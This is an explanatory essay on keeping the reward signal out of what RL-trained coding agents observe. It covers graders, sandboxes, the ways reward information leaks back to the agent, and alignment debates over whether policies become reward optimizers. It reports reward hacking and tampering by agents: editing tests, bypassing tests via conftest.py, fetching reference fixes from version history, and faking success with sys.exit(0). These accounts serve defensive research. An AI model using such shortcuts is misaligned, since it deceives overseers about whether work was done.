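# Keeping the Reward Signal Out of What a Trained Agent Sees

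## Where the reward goes when a policy is trained

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Researchers have used it to control simulated and real robots and to play Go and the video game Dota (OpenAI, *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*). It is now also a standard stage in building language models that write code.

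In every such system, the training algorithm uses the score. The designers decide whether the program also receives the score as input while it works.

Training adjusts the policy, a neural network that maps inputs to actions. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very long list of numbers usually written as θ. An agent is a policy acting in an environment, and an episode (also called a "trajectory" or "rollout") is one attempt at a task, from the first input to the last action. Observations are everything the policy receives as input during an episode. For a language model, they are the contents of its context: the prompt, the text it has produced so far, and the output of any tools it has used. The reward signal is the number that training code assigns to the behaviour and uses to adjust the policy.

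The grader is whatever produces the reward. It can be a set of hidden tests, a rule, a person or another model, and one training run may use several. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) ran code against prepared test cases, checked the final answers to mathematics problems by rule, and used reward models, networks meant to capture human preferences, for general conversation. The company did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies learn to exploit them.

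### One coding task from start to finish

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe a complete run of this kind on an open-weight language model, Kimi K2.7 Code. They work at Surge AI, a data vendor, and trained the model on the company's own tasks, which is a reason for caution about the gains they report but hardly about their description of how the training was run.

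Each of the 1,000 repository tasks consists of a real software project, frozen at a particular version, and a written request for a change. An episode begins when the request enters the model's context. The model writes a shell command, an isolated sandbox executes it, the output goes into the context, and the model writes its next command. This can continue until the context holds 262,144 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model can write and run its own tests, but it has no reference solution and never has access to the tests that will grade the requested change.

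When the episode ends, the sandbox runs the task's tests on the project as the model left it. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested behaviour, and pass-to-pass tests check that existing behaviour still works. The reward is the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that succeed, or zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. With 12 fail-to-pass tests, a solution that passes 3 scores 0.25, and one that passes all 12 but fails 1 of 100 pass-to-pass tests scores 0. Some pass-to-pass tests come from the project's own test suite, which an agent can ordinarily open and run, so the agent may see part of what determines its score even though it does not see the score.

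An attempt is scored after the policy has written its last token, and the score goes to the training code. To calculate the attempt's advantage, the code takes its score, subtracts the average score of eight attempts at the same task, including this one, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the eight scores are 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The average is 0.5, so an attempt that scored 0.25 has an advantage of about −0.8, and the update makes its tokens less likely. If the other seven attempts had all scored 0, the same 0.25 would have had an advantage above 2, and the update would have made those tokens more likely.

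The update applies only to the tokens the model generated. The training code masks out tool outputs because they count as input. The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks, each from a fresh prompt. This run had 216 updates, and each batch held 16 tasks with eight attempts per task.

Partial credit makes it less likely that all eight attempts in a group get the same score. When they do, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Other designs reward only a fully correct solution, an option that *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) presents alongside the pass fraction. Mehta and colleagues calculate that with this all-or-nothing scoring and a 10% chance of success per attempt, all eight scores are the same in 43% of groups.

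### The update rule

The formula behind this procedure is the policy gradient. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* derives its simplest version:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; R(\tau)\right]$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters θ, gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. For a language model $a_t$ is the next token and $s_t$ is the context up to that point.
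- $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters: the direction in which a small change to θ raises the quantity after it fastest. So $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely.
- τ is an episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}$ is the average over episodes that the current policy produces. The sum runs over the steps of the episode, from 0 to T.
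- $R(\tau)$ is the return, the total reward for the episode. In the coding task it is a single number.
- $J(\pi_\theta)$ is the expected return, the average score the policy would get over very many episodes.

The training code estimates the average from a batch of real episodes and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction, θ ← θ + α∇J, where α is the step size.

The return R multiplies the gradient but does not appear in π. Suppose the policy gives a command a probability of 20% and chooses it. If the network uses the softmax function to turn raw scores into probabilities, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that command's raw score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The step for that score is 0.8α if the episode ends with a return of 1, 0.2α if the return is 0.25, and zero if the return is 0. The probability was 20% in all three cases because the return did not yet exist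 when the policy chose the command.

The derivation shows why the grader can be kept separate from the policy. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so their gradients are zero and they drop out. The algorithm therefore needs only the reward the grader outputs, not access to its workings, so the grader can be a hidden test suite.

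The sample code in OpenAI's tutorial has the same structure. The function that computes the policy takes only the observation, `obs`. A separate function calls it, looks up the log-probability of the action taken, and multiplies it by `weights`, which holds the episode's return and is never passed to the policy.

In practice, most algorithms replace R with something less noisy. They often use a value network, or critic, which is a second network that estimates how much return to expect from a given situation. Subtracting its estimate from the actual return gives an advantage, as subtracting the group average did in the coding task. The critic is trained directly on reward, by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that episodes earned. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the critic for language models as an additional copy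 of the model that predicts a value for every token. The training algorithm uses these values, but the policy still chooses the tokens. Group-based methods like the one in the coding task need no critic.

A designer can still show reward to the policy, because the situation $s_t$ can contain anything, including the reward from the previous step or from earlier attempts. The formula stays the same, but reward then enters it twice, as an input to π and as the multiplier outside it. A design has *reward as input* if its observations include reward, and *withheld reward* if the reward signal never enters them, as in the coding task above.

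*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) describes training from the perspective of a policy that isn't shown its reward. The policy starts each episode with no memory of earlier ones and with slightly different parameters. Ringer rejects the usual comparison with a dog that sits to get a biscuit, and instead compares training to a breeder who keeps the dogs that sit but gives them no biscuits. As one reader commented under the essay, the claim that models don't get reward is too strong for reinforcement learning in general, because a system can be built to give the model its reward, although the common methods don't do this.

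### Two meanings of "RL agent"

Textbooks blur the line between the training algorithm and the policy. OpenAI writes in the introductory chapter of its tutorial that the agent "perceives a reward signal from the environment" and that its goal is to maximize the total reward. But the tutorial's code doesn't give the policy a reward signal. The passage and the code are consistent only if "agent" means the policy and its training algorithm together. The chapter also mentions that people often say "policy" instead of "agent", as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward."

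Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, pointed out the resulting ambiguity in an online discussion in 2019. Some people use "RL agent" to mean a policy trained by a reinforcement learning algorithm, while others use it to mean an agent that maximizes expected reward, with the reward given as an input. His example of the latter was AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealized mathematical agent. An agent can fit the first meaning without fitting the second, and Dai suggested separate names, "RL-trained agent" and "reward-maximizer". The other participant answered that he only used the first meaning and found the other usage confused. Dai replied that the term originally meant an agent designed to solve a reinforcement learning problem, and that a web search still turns up many authors who describe the agent's goal as maximizing reward.

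The scope of a result depends on how "RL agent" is defined. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines an RL agent in a footnote as any agent that optimizes a reward signal, and in its models the agent receives the observed reward as an input. Its theorems are about reward-maximizers. Whether they apply to a language model trained on hidden tests depends on whether that training produces a reward-maximizer, and the definition doesn't answer that question.

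### Reward optimizers, specification gaming and reward tampering

A policy can earn a lot of reward without aiming at it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. For example, the taste of pizza triggers reward in a person's brain, and a reward optimizer would choose that reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Because the definition concerns only choices, an agent can meet it without any explicit internal representation of reward. Turner guesses in a footnote that most people, unless really hungry, would make a similar choice and take the pleasure of pizza over a pizza that gave none, though he doubts that pleasure and reward are the same thing in the brain.

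During ordinary training, getting reward and finishing the task usually go together. If a policy gets reward exactly when it finishes the task, its record looks the same whether it would prefer the reward or the finished task. An observer can tell which it would prefer only from a situation where one can happen without the other.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designers intended. The definition concerns results, whatever the agent's motive. In one example, designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game circled to hit the same green blocks for points and never finished the course. Neither example shows that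 the agent was a reward optimizer. If the designers had corrected the scoring and stopped training, an arm that had merely learned to flip blocks would have kept flipping them, while a reward optimizer that knew of the change would have stopped. A reward optimizer might also never game its specification, as long as honest work was the surest way to a high score.

*Reward tampering* means changing the mechanism that computes or records the reward. Everitt and colleagues divide it into tampering with the reward function itself, for instance by rewriting its source code, and tampering with the information the function gets about the world. They don't count gaming an intact function as tampering. Krakovna and colleagues instead list tampering among the problems of specification gaming. The narrower usage is more helpful here, although some cases are still hard to classify. For example, a simulated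 hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that a human evaluator believed it had grasped the object. Krakovna and colleagues count this as gaming, but the hand also corrupted the evaluator's view, which is close to Everitt's second kind of tampering.

The coding task shows the difference between the terms more clearly. Suppose the request is for a faster search function and the hidden tests check only that the results are correct. A policy that submits a slow function with correct results has gamed the specification, while one that edits the test program to report full marks has tampered. Either act could come from a habit that training happened to strengthen, and neither alone proves that the policy would reliably choose a high score over doing the task as requested.

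When Dai proposed his two names, he illustrated them with the conjecture that an RL-trained agent with no direct access to its step rewards during training seems less likely to become a reward-maximizer. Language models are a hard test of this conjecture because, before any reinforcement learning, they learn in pretraining to predict large amounts of text, some of which explains what rewards and graders are. Does keeping the reward signal out of a policy's observations stop it from becoming a reward optimizer, or can the policy learn enough about reward from other sources to pursue a reward it has never observed?

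## Designs that withhold reward, and how information about it gets back in

Training code can keep the reward out of a policy's observations simply by not writing it there. The policy's environment is harder to control. A coding agent works in a file system with real tools, and whatever it reads, runs or downloads becomes part of its context. Developers therefore separate the grader from the agent, and their published accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe how they do this and where the separation fails.

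### Where and when the grader runs

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe the system that Amazon uses to train coding agents. In two weeks it created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs. An attempt at a task goes through these steps:

1. A worker process takes a task and obtains a sandbox that holds the project's files.
2. The policy, which runs on other machines, alternates between generating text and running commands in the sandbox.
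3. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch, which is the difference between the original project and the project as the agent left it.
4. The trainer applies the patch in a second sandbox, restores the official tests and runs them.
5. The trainer releases both sandboxes and sends the reward to the learner, the code that updates the policy.

In *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), as in the coding task described earlier, grading begins only after the episode ends. A verifier gives each attempt a reward of 0 or 1, which goes into a data buffer with the recorded attempt for the trainer to read. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four separate modules: one generates responses, one runs reward models on them, one computes rule-based rewards and one updates the parameters. To save time, the rule-based module runs while other modules are still working, but its output goes to training and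 not into any prompt.

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) computes feedback while the agent is still working but never shows it to the agent. Each episode has two sandboxes. The agent works in the first, and whenever it changes the project, the training code repeats the change in the second and runs the grading tests there. With the paper's weights, a step that fixes two of four target tests gets a credit of 0.1. If the next step breaks one of 100 tests that used to pass, it gets −0.021. A further rule passes part of these credits back to earlier steps. The training code adds the credits to the advantages of the individual steps.

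Tests are only one kind of grader. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's model team scores office-type tasks against a list of yes-or-no criteria, checking some with a program and the rest with a language model. For other tasks, a grader ranks a group of attempts by quality. The reward then depends partly on attempts in other sandboxes, so a policy could not work it out exactly even if it understood its own attempt perfectly. People can grade too, but they are slow, so developers often train a reward model on comparisons instead. For the helpfulness data in *DeepSeek-R1*, another language model made those comparisons.

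The policy's inputs differ from task to task. In *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of agents that repair software, the model receives the problem description and its own interaction history. The table shows this case alongside three others.

| Task | In the policy's context | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair (*One to More, More to One*) | Problem description, its own commands and their output | Verdict of the grading tests |
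| Competition programming (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Problem, constraints, example inputs and outputs | Hidden test cases and their verdict |
| General questions (*DeepSeek-R1*) | The question | Score from a reward model |
| Reproducing a security flaw (*MiMo-V2.6*) | Source code, compiled program, type and location of the required crash | Verdict of a text-matching rule |

An agent that can reach the grader can change the reward as well as see information about it, so the separation has to prevent both. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a verifier that runs the agent's code under a user account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write to the reward file. The verifier also ends the agent's processes before computing the reward. Amazon learned of one gap when an agent bypassed the tests using `conftest.py`, a configuration file for a Python testing tool. The trainer now leaves test-configuration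 files out of the patch. In another check, an unrelated program on the same cluster ran commands inside sandboxes. Yan and colleagues note that a program with the same access to a grading sandbox could change its files and the reward, and their system now requires a token for every command.

Those are openings for reward tampering. Information can also flow from the grader or its standard back to the policy, even in an environment that nobody has attacked.

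### Visible tests and scores

Agents can usually run some tests, whether the project's own or ones they have written, and the results often track the hidden reward.

Suppose the reward R is 1 or 0 with equal chance, and the visible tests T agree with it 95% of the time. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and the outcome of a fair coin flip is worth 1 bit, so a policy that saw the reward would gain 1 bit. After it sees the tests instead, its remaining uncertainty is

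$$H(R \mid T) = -0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

The visible tests therefore give about 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, compared with 1 bit from the reward. They would give 0.19 bits at 75% agreement and none at 50%.

The result also depends on how hard the task is. If only one attempt in ten succeeds and the tests still agree with the reward 95% of the time, seeing the reward gives the agent only 0.47 bits of information, and seeing the tests gives it 0.30. A pass then means a 68% chance of reward, because failed attempts far outnumber successful ones and some of them pass the tests.

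Training can change the agreement rate. A policy might learn to write the visible tests' expected outputs directly into its program. The visible tests would then always pass, so their results would carry no information. Where the official tests are public, *Multi-step SWE* guards against this by also running altered versions of them in grading, for instance with different account balances, whose expected outputs the agent has never seen. An agent that copies the public answers fails these altered tests even though it passes the visible ones.

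An agent that plays a game from screen images can read its full reward from them if the screen displays the score and the training code rewards increases in the score. The reward is then an input to the policy, even if the designers meant to withhold it.

These bits measure only how well a policy could predict its reward. An agent trying only to write working programs would run the visible tests just as often.

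### The grading rule in the prompt

A developer can withhold every score and still reveal how the scoring works. The template for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's model trained only by reinforcement learning, includes an instruction to put the reasoning and the answer inside particular tags. The format reward for using these tags has the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. The policy can therefore infer from its own output whether it has earned the format reward.

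In Xiaomi's security tasks, the agent must construct an input that triggers a particular flaw in a program. The grader accepts the input if it causes the type of crash named in the task description, in the function named there. The agent also has the compiled program, so it can try an input and compare the crash with the description before submitting. It can therefore work out the reward almost with certainty, even though the reward never appears in its context.

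The team did this on purpose. Descriptions in CyberGym, an existing set of similar tasks, were often too broad or simply wrong, so an agent could do what the text asked and still fail. In general, the less an agent knows about a hidden grader's standard, the more likely the grader is to penalize work that meets the request. For its programming tasks, the *MiMo-V2.6* team revises or removes tests that enforce requirements the task description never mentions. *One to More, More to One* dropped 113 of the 731 tasks in a public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because of problems that included underspecified grading. It also rejects descriptions that contain the paths of the source or test files or code from the reference solution. A fair description has to convey the standard, so a developer can at most avoid revealing anything more.

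How much a stated rule reveals depends on whether the policy can apply it. An agent can easily check "The crash must be in this function," but it may know the complete rule "The search must return correct results" and still have no idea whether its program will pass.

### Solutions left in the environment

Programming tasks often come from the history of real projects, where somebody has already solved the problem. An agent that finds the published fix can be almost certain that it will pass the hidden tests.

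Before adding defences, Du and colleagues measured how often agents did such things. Agents read the project's version history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. They edited test files, which is closer to tampering, in 2.4% to 19.4%. The defences collapse the version history into a single entry while the agent works, use a component that the agent can't modify to block network access, and withhold the grading tests until the attempt is over.

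Instructions alone are much less effective. *AuraForge* (2026) tested 26 combinations of agent and model on programming tasks, with instructions not to retrieve the reference solution but with the version history and the network left open. Agents retrieved it anyway in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in up to 40% of its runs. These were evaluation runs, so they show what trained models do when a solution is within reach but provide little evidence about what further training would reinforce.

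Developers check a task by applying the reference solution and running the tests, which can leave build logs, verifier outputs and compiled files in the environment. Xiaomi's team deletes these and then has a "hack agent" look for whatever remains. The agent found many hacking routes that the team had not observed during training, and the team repeated the cleaning and searching until it found no more. The team still audits attempts during training, because a changing policy may find a shortcut that the hack agent missed, and it gives zero reward to attempts that it confirms as hacks.

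*The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes leaks present in the environment from the start, such as an uncleaned version history or visible tests, from shortcuts that depend on how the agent looks for information. Developers can remove the leaks by cleaning the environment in advance. For the shortcuts, they have to record the agent's commands, network access and opened files, and examine what it did.

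### Error messages

Error messages give a weaker signal, but almost every coding agent receives them. In *UnifiedPlayers* (2026), the sandbox runs the policy's code and returns the printed output, the error text and the exit status (a number that indicates whether the program ended normally) as the policy's next observation. The programs that judge the attempt run separately.

A crash tells the agent more about its reward than a clean run does, because a program that crashes will probably fail the hidden tests, while one that runs may still be wrong. Suppose again that half of all attempts earn the reward, that no successful program crashes, and that 40% of the failed ones do. Seeing whether the program crashed then gives an average of 0.24 bits of information about the reward. An agent that sees a crash knows its reward will be zero unless it changes something, whereas a clean run raises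 the chance of reward only from 50% to 62.5%.

A failed grading test often prints the expected value next to the actual one, so an agent that reads the output can copy the expected value. This is a practical reason to run the grading tests after the last action, in a sandbox whose output never enters the agent's context.

Some errors show that a task is broken. If the project can't be built, or the grader needs a network connection that it doesn't have, the reward is zero whatever the agent does. Du and colleagues give no weight in training to attempts that failed for such reasons, because otherwise training would discourage behaviour that had no effect on the score.

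### Memory files and joined episodes

The designs described so far assume that an episode starts with no trace of earlier ones. That assumption fails for the many agents that keep a memory file for later sessions. If a note records that last week's approach failed the hidden tests, the policy will read about an earlier reward in a later episode, even if its parameters have not changed in between.

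Developers can produce the same effect deliberately by joining several attempts into one long episode and showing the result of each attempt before the next begins. During the third attempt, the policy sees the rewards for the first two but not for the third, so the design combines withheld reward with reward as input. A task with several stages can reveal earlier results by accident. If the second request arrives only when the work on the first has passed, an agent that receives it can infer that its earlier work passed.

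An earlier reward helps predict a later one on the same task when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the policy solves half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and it can't tell from the description which kind it has. Its overall success rate is 50%, but two attempts at the same task get the same reward 82% of the time, so the first result gives 0.32 bits of information about the second. The first result gives more information about whether to continue with the same approach, which is why researchers build recurrent agents that receive their previous reward at every step.

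### A critic that shares weights with the policy

A critic learns to predict reward. If it is a separate network from the policy, as in the design Lambert describes, it affects the policy only through the updates. Some systems save memory by having the policy and critic share a body with two outputs, one for actions and one for the prediction.

Call the shared parameters φ, the critic's prediction $V(s)$ and the actual return R. Training adds to the policy's own loss a term for the critic's error, $c\,(V(s) - R)^2$, where c sets how much the error counts. The gradient of that term with respect to φ is

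$$2c\,(V(s) - R)\,\frac{\partial V(s)}{\partial \varphi}$$

If the critic predicted 0.8 and the attempt earned 0, the update changes the features φ so that similar situations yield a lower prediction. The policy computes its actions from the same φ, so it uses features trained to predict reward even though reward never appeared in its observations.

Unlike the other leaks, a shared critic's prediction is computed from the current observations and the parameters, so it adds no information about the current attempt's reward beyond what they already contain. If the visible tests give 0.71 bits, a shared critic does not raise that figure. It may make the information easier to use, since the prediction is already computed in the same network that chooses the action.

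Group-based methods avoid the question because they have no critic. *DeepSeek-R1* uses such a method partly to save memory and partly because the final reward is hard to predict from a half-finished response that the model may still revise. *One to More, More to One* drops the critic for similar reasons, and neither paper does so to hide reward from the policy.

### What withholding costs

A policy that doesn't see its reward can't use it to adjust its behavior during the task, and the training update comes too late to help that attempt.

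An invented example illustrates the size of the loss. An agent can make two independent attempts at a task and submit one, and each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct. If the agent sees the true reward of the first attempt, it submits that attempt when it is correct and otherwise tries again, so it succeeds 75% of the time. If it gets no feedback, it has no way to choose between the attempts and succeeds 50% of the time. If it sees the results of tests that agree with the reward 95% of the time, it keeps a first attempt that passes and otherwise submits the second, so it succeeds 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 72.5% of the time.

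The visible tests recover 22.5 of the 25 percentage points lost by withholding the reward. But they also let most of the information about the reward back in, because feedback that helps the agent improve an attempt also helps it predict the attempt's score.

The disadvantage of withholding reward information is larger where no such substitute exists. In the system that Cui and colleagues built, the training code detects within a few steps that an edit has broken a test that used to pass, but the agent may keep working for another hour without finding out. Telling the agent would probably help it finish that task. But withholding the results makes training more like deployment, where an agent will usually have no grading tests and one that had come to rely on their results would have to work without them.

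### The opposite approach: telling the model how it is scored

All of these measures try to limit what a policy knows about its reward. A proposal from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, takes the opposite approach. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders and Alex start from the view that flawed scoring will probably teach models some bad motives, and suggest that developers choose which ones. A "spillway motivation" would absorb the pressure from reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) before it strengthened a worse motive, such as a desire for long-term power, much as a dam's spillway carries excess water away through a safe channel.

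The motivation they have in mind is a desire to score well on the current task, according to the scoring criteria that the model has been given. They want it to have three main features:

- **Satiability.** Developers can satisfy the desire cheaply, by guaranteeing the maximum score.
- **Credulity.** The model believes developers when they describe the scoring or promise a reward.
- **Stability.** The motivation doesn't change during deployment unless developers change it.

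Developers would instil the desire for a score before reinforcement learning begins, for example through the document that sets out the model's intended character, synthetic-document training, or examples of suitable reasoning. Suppose the model then can't pass its tests honestly during training and ends the program early with `sys.exit(0)`, a command that reports success. Developers hope the update strengthens the already prominent desire for a score without strengthening more dangerous motives.

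In deployment, the prompt would guarantee the maximum score for any faithful attempt. The proposed text also offers the model access to a scoring function that always returns the maximum. A model facing the same difficulty would then have no reason to fake success, and could try to fix the program or admit that it had failed. This depends on the model still having some good motives to act on once its desire for a score is satisfied, which the proposal describes as an important uncertainty.

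The proposal defines the score as what the scoring function would assign to the model's output, regardless of any stored number, so it doesn't require showing the model its reward. Similarly, a student may care about what an essay deserves even if the teacher records the wrong mark. A developer could keep the reward signal out of the policy's observations and still explain the scoring in full. The proposal conflicts with withholding over what the model should know and care about.

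The case for disclosure rests largely on the fact that information about the reward leaks. If a policy can work out its scoring rule from tests, prompts and error messages, and has read about rewards in pretraining, developers may do better to tell it the rule and shape its attitude than to let it form an attitude on its own. Anders and Alex add that current models sometimes explain their reward hacking as what the user wanted, and a model with an accurate and acceptable account of its behaviour might admit to reward hacking more readily.

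The case against disclosure is that it could create the problem. If withholding reward information does prevent a policy from forming goals about reward, a developer who teaches the policy to want a high score removes that protection. The two writers concede that their method could make models hack earlier and more often in training, and could make them better at scheming, because a single goal supports planning in a way that a set of habits doesn't. A model might also tie the skills it learns to the pursuit of a score and work less hard once it has the maximum. It is also difficult to train a model to believe what it is told when many training tasks contain false statements, such as an invented user with an invented problem. The writers suggest reserving a section of the prompt for statements that are always literally true.

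Whether a guaranteed score prevents hacking depends on why the model hacks. If a model calls `sys.exit(0)` to get a high score, the guarantee removes its reason for doing so. If it does so out of habit, because training happened to reinforce that command, the guarantee changes nothing, and the two writers say their proposal would fail. They think such habits are easier to spot and train away, but they made the proposal before they had experimental results. They also describe it as a backup plan, with drawbacks that may make it undesirable for developers who are confident they can produce an aligned model another way.

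## The argument that a policy cannot pursue a reward it never sees

Most developers keep reward out of a policy's observations because ordinary training doesn't require the policy to see it. Some writers on AI alignment argue, based on how training works, that a policy that never sees its reward will not come to want it.

In *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Mikulik distinguishes what a thing is optimized for from what it pursues. A bottle cap can be heavily optimized and still pursue nothing. Evolution selected humans for replication, but people care about things that tend to accompany it, such as starting a family or having a legacy. If they cared about replication directly, far more of them would donate eggs and sperm.

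A trained policy's goal can likewise differ from what training rewarded. Suppose an agent learns to find the exit door in mazes where every exit door is red. Researchers then freeze the policy and move the agent to mazes with blue exit doors and red objects in other places. The agent might walk to the blue doors, break down and twitch or walk into walls, or find the red object in every maze as skilfully as before. An observer might say that an agent that walks to blue doors is pursuing doors and one that walks to red objects is pursuing red things, even though training rewarded both for the same thing. Mikulik concludes that an agent's goals, so far as it has any, depend only on its policy and are distinct from the reward signal.

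Combined with Turner's account in *Reward is not the optimization target* of what an update does to a network, the full argument runs as follows:

1. While it works, a policy computes each action from its observations and its parameters. If the design withholds reward, neither contains the score for the current attempt.
2. Reward affects the policy only through updates, which make actions that scored well more likely in the kind of situation where the policy took them.
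3. The policy arrived at those actions by processing what it observed, such as doors, walls or pieces of trash, so the updates mostly strengthen processing of that kind.
4. If training gives the policy a goal, the goal will therefore concern doors, trash or whatever else the policy was dealing with when it scored well.
5. A policy cannot pursue something it has no direct access to, so its goal is not the reward.

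The policy's inputs and the timing of its updates follow directly from the update rule. The dispute is over what kind of processing those updates strengthen and whether a policy needs direct access to something to pursue it.

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people think of pleasure. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is handling trash, bins and motor commands, so each press strengthens rules such as grabbing any trash in the middle of the camera's view. Later the robot works out that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, the update would make it press the button more often and put away less trash, so a robot that has come to care about trash has no reason to press it.

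Turner applies the claim only to methods like the policy gradient, where the system doesn't plan with a learned model of its environment. He expects reward to become a secondary and fairly weak value in generally intelligent agents. In November 2022 he withdrew his original wording, which had reward reinforcing whatever computations came before it, because this isn't true in general. He replaced it with the more modest claim in the list above, that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

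Turner argues that training selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward itself. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Ringer's example is a dog breeder who keeps every dog that sits, whatever made it sit. This is a good answer to the obvious objection that training must produce policies that want reward because it selects for policies that get a lot of it. But it gives no reason to think that training won't produce them, because a policy that wants reward passes the same selection.

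### A light that shows genetic fitness

In a comment on *Utility ≠ Reward*, a reader asked what would happen if an agent had access to its reward during training. The reader compared this to a small light in the corner of a person's visual field that comes on whenever they do something that increases the number or fitness of their descendants.

The light would help people judge which of their plans were promising, although they would still have to think of the plans, and an agent trained this way would eventually have to manage without it. It would also give people something new to want. The reader suggested that evolution had trouble making humans care about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it while they were evolving. With the light, they might have come to want the light itself and learned only later that a physical process determined when it switched on. Anyone who wanted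 the light on would then have a reason to interfere with that process. The reader therefore expected that showing an agent its reward would make reward tampering more likely.

Another reader asked how anyone could build such a light, since whether joining a start-up raises a person's fitness depends on what the person does afterwards. For a trained agent it would be easy to build, because it would just display the reward that the training algorithm already receives. Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Mikulik on the essay's ideas, replied that he had been thinking about the same thing and published a proposal for testing it.

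The reader's analogy and Mikulik give different reasons for expecting withheld reward to matter. Mikulik's reason is that the policy has no access to the reward. In the analogy, humans lacked the concept, and the light matters because it would have given them something to form a concept around. Both reasons lead to the same prediction for an agent that learns about the world only through its own observations, but they lead to different predictions for an agent that can get the concept some other way.

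### Wei Dai's story, and three replies

Turner wrote that he knew of no convincing step-by-step account of how an agent would come to optimize reward, and asked for one. Wei Dai supplied one in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. It begins with a design in which reward is an input:

1. The agent receives its reward as a number in its input stream, and the training code also uses the number for updates.
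2. If the agent has developed curiosity, it wonders what the number is and notices that it is correlated with its own behaviour.
3. If it has also developed some ability to explore or to reflect, it asks itself whether trying to increase the number would be a good idea.
4. It may well answer "bad". But an agent altered slightly so as to answer "good" would get more reward, so training pushes the policy in that direction.

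Dai didn't think this was guaranteed to happen, only likely enough that people should take the possibility seriously.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, replied that the training algorithm adjusts the policy based on what the policy did, without checking in advance which altered agent would score better. If the agent never tries answering "good", no gradient pushes it toward that answer. Turner similarly argues in the essay that textbook theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy assume, roughly, that the agent keeps trying everything, which would soon destroy a real agent. If the theorems applied to real agents, he says, the existence of a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually force every learner to travel there and take it.

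Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, disagreed with Pope. He argued that if one of the policy's parameters set how hard it tries to get reward, the gradient with respect to that parameter would surely point towards trying harder. Oliver Sourbut sided partly with each of them. He said that an algorithm that learns from samples can't strengthen an action the policy has never taken, except as a side effect of strengthening similar ones, but that much of the work in reinforcement learning goes into making agents explore enough. Turner's own objection was that habits learned earlier would "starve" the gradient. If an agent already grabs every lollipop it sees, also wanting reward would not get it any more lollipops, so training would not strengthen that desire.

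A small model shows how these positions fit together. A policy chooses between action A, which earns a reward of 1, and action B, which earns 0. Its preference for A has two sources: habit, which contributes an amount h, and the network's own prediction of which action will earn reward, which contributes w·m. Here m is 1 when the network predicts A, and w is the weight the policy gives to that prediction. The probability of choosing A is

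$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h + w m)}}$$

Since A earns 1 and B earns 0, the expected reward J equals p, and its gradient with respect to w is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = p\,(1 - p)\,m$$

The gradient is positive even if w is zero, so a policy that predicts its reward but has so far ignored the prediction still gets a push towards using it, as Gray claimed. When p is 50%, the push is 0.25. In Pope's case, the policy almost never tries A. If p is 0.1%, the push is about 0.001, and there is a 90% chance that the policy never chooses A in 100 attempts and learns nothing. In Turner's case, habit already makes the policy choose A almost every time. If p is 99%, the push is 0.0099, about 25 times weaker than at 50%.

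Whether Pope's objection applies also depends on where the agent makes the decision. In the small model, the weight on predicted reward varies continuously inside the network, and training can increase it even if the agent has never tried a higher value. If the agent writes out its reasoning, as many language models do, the word "good" is an action. The policy has to produce that word, or something similar, at least occasionally before an update can make it more common. Gray thought this offered little protection, because the first time an agent considered trying harder for reward, it would probably get hooked.

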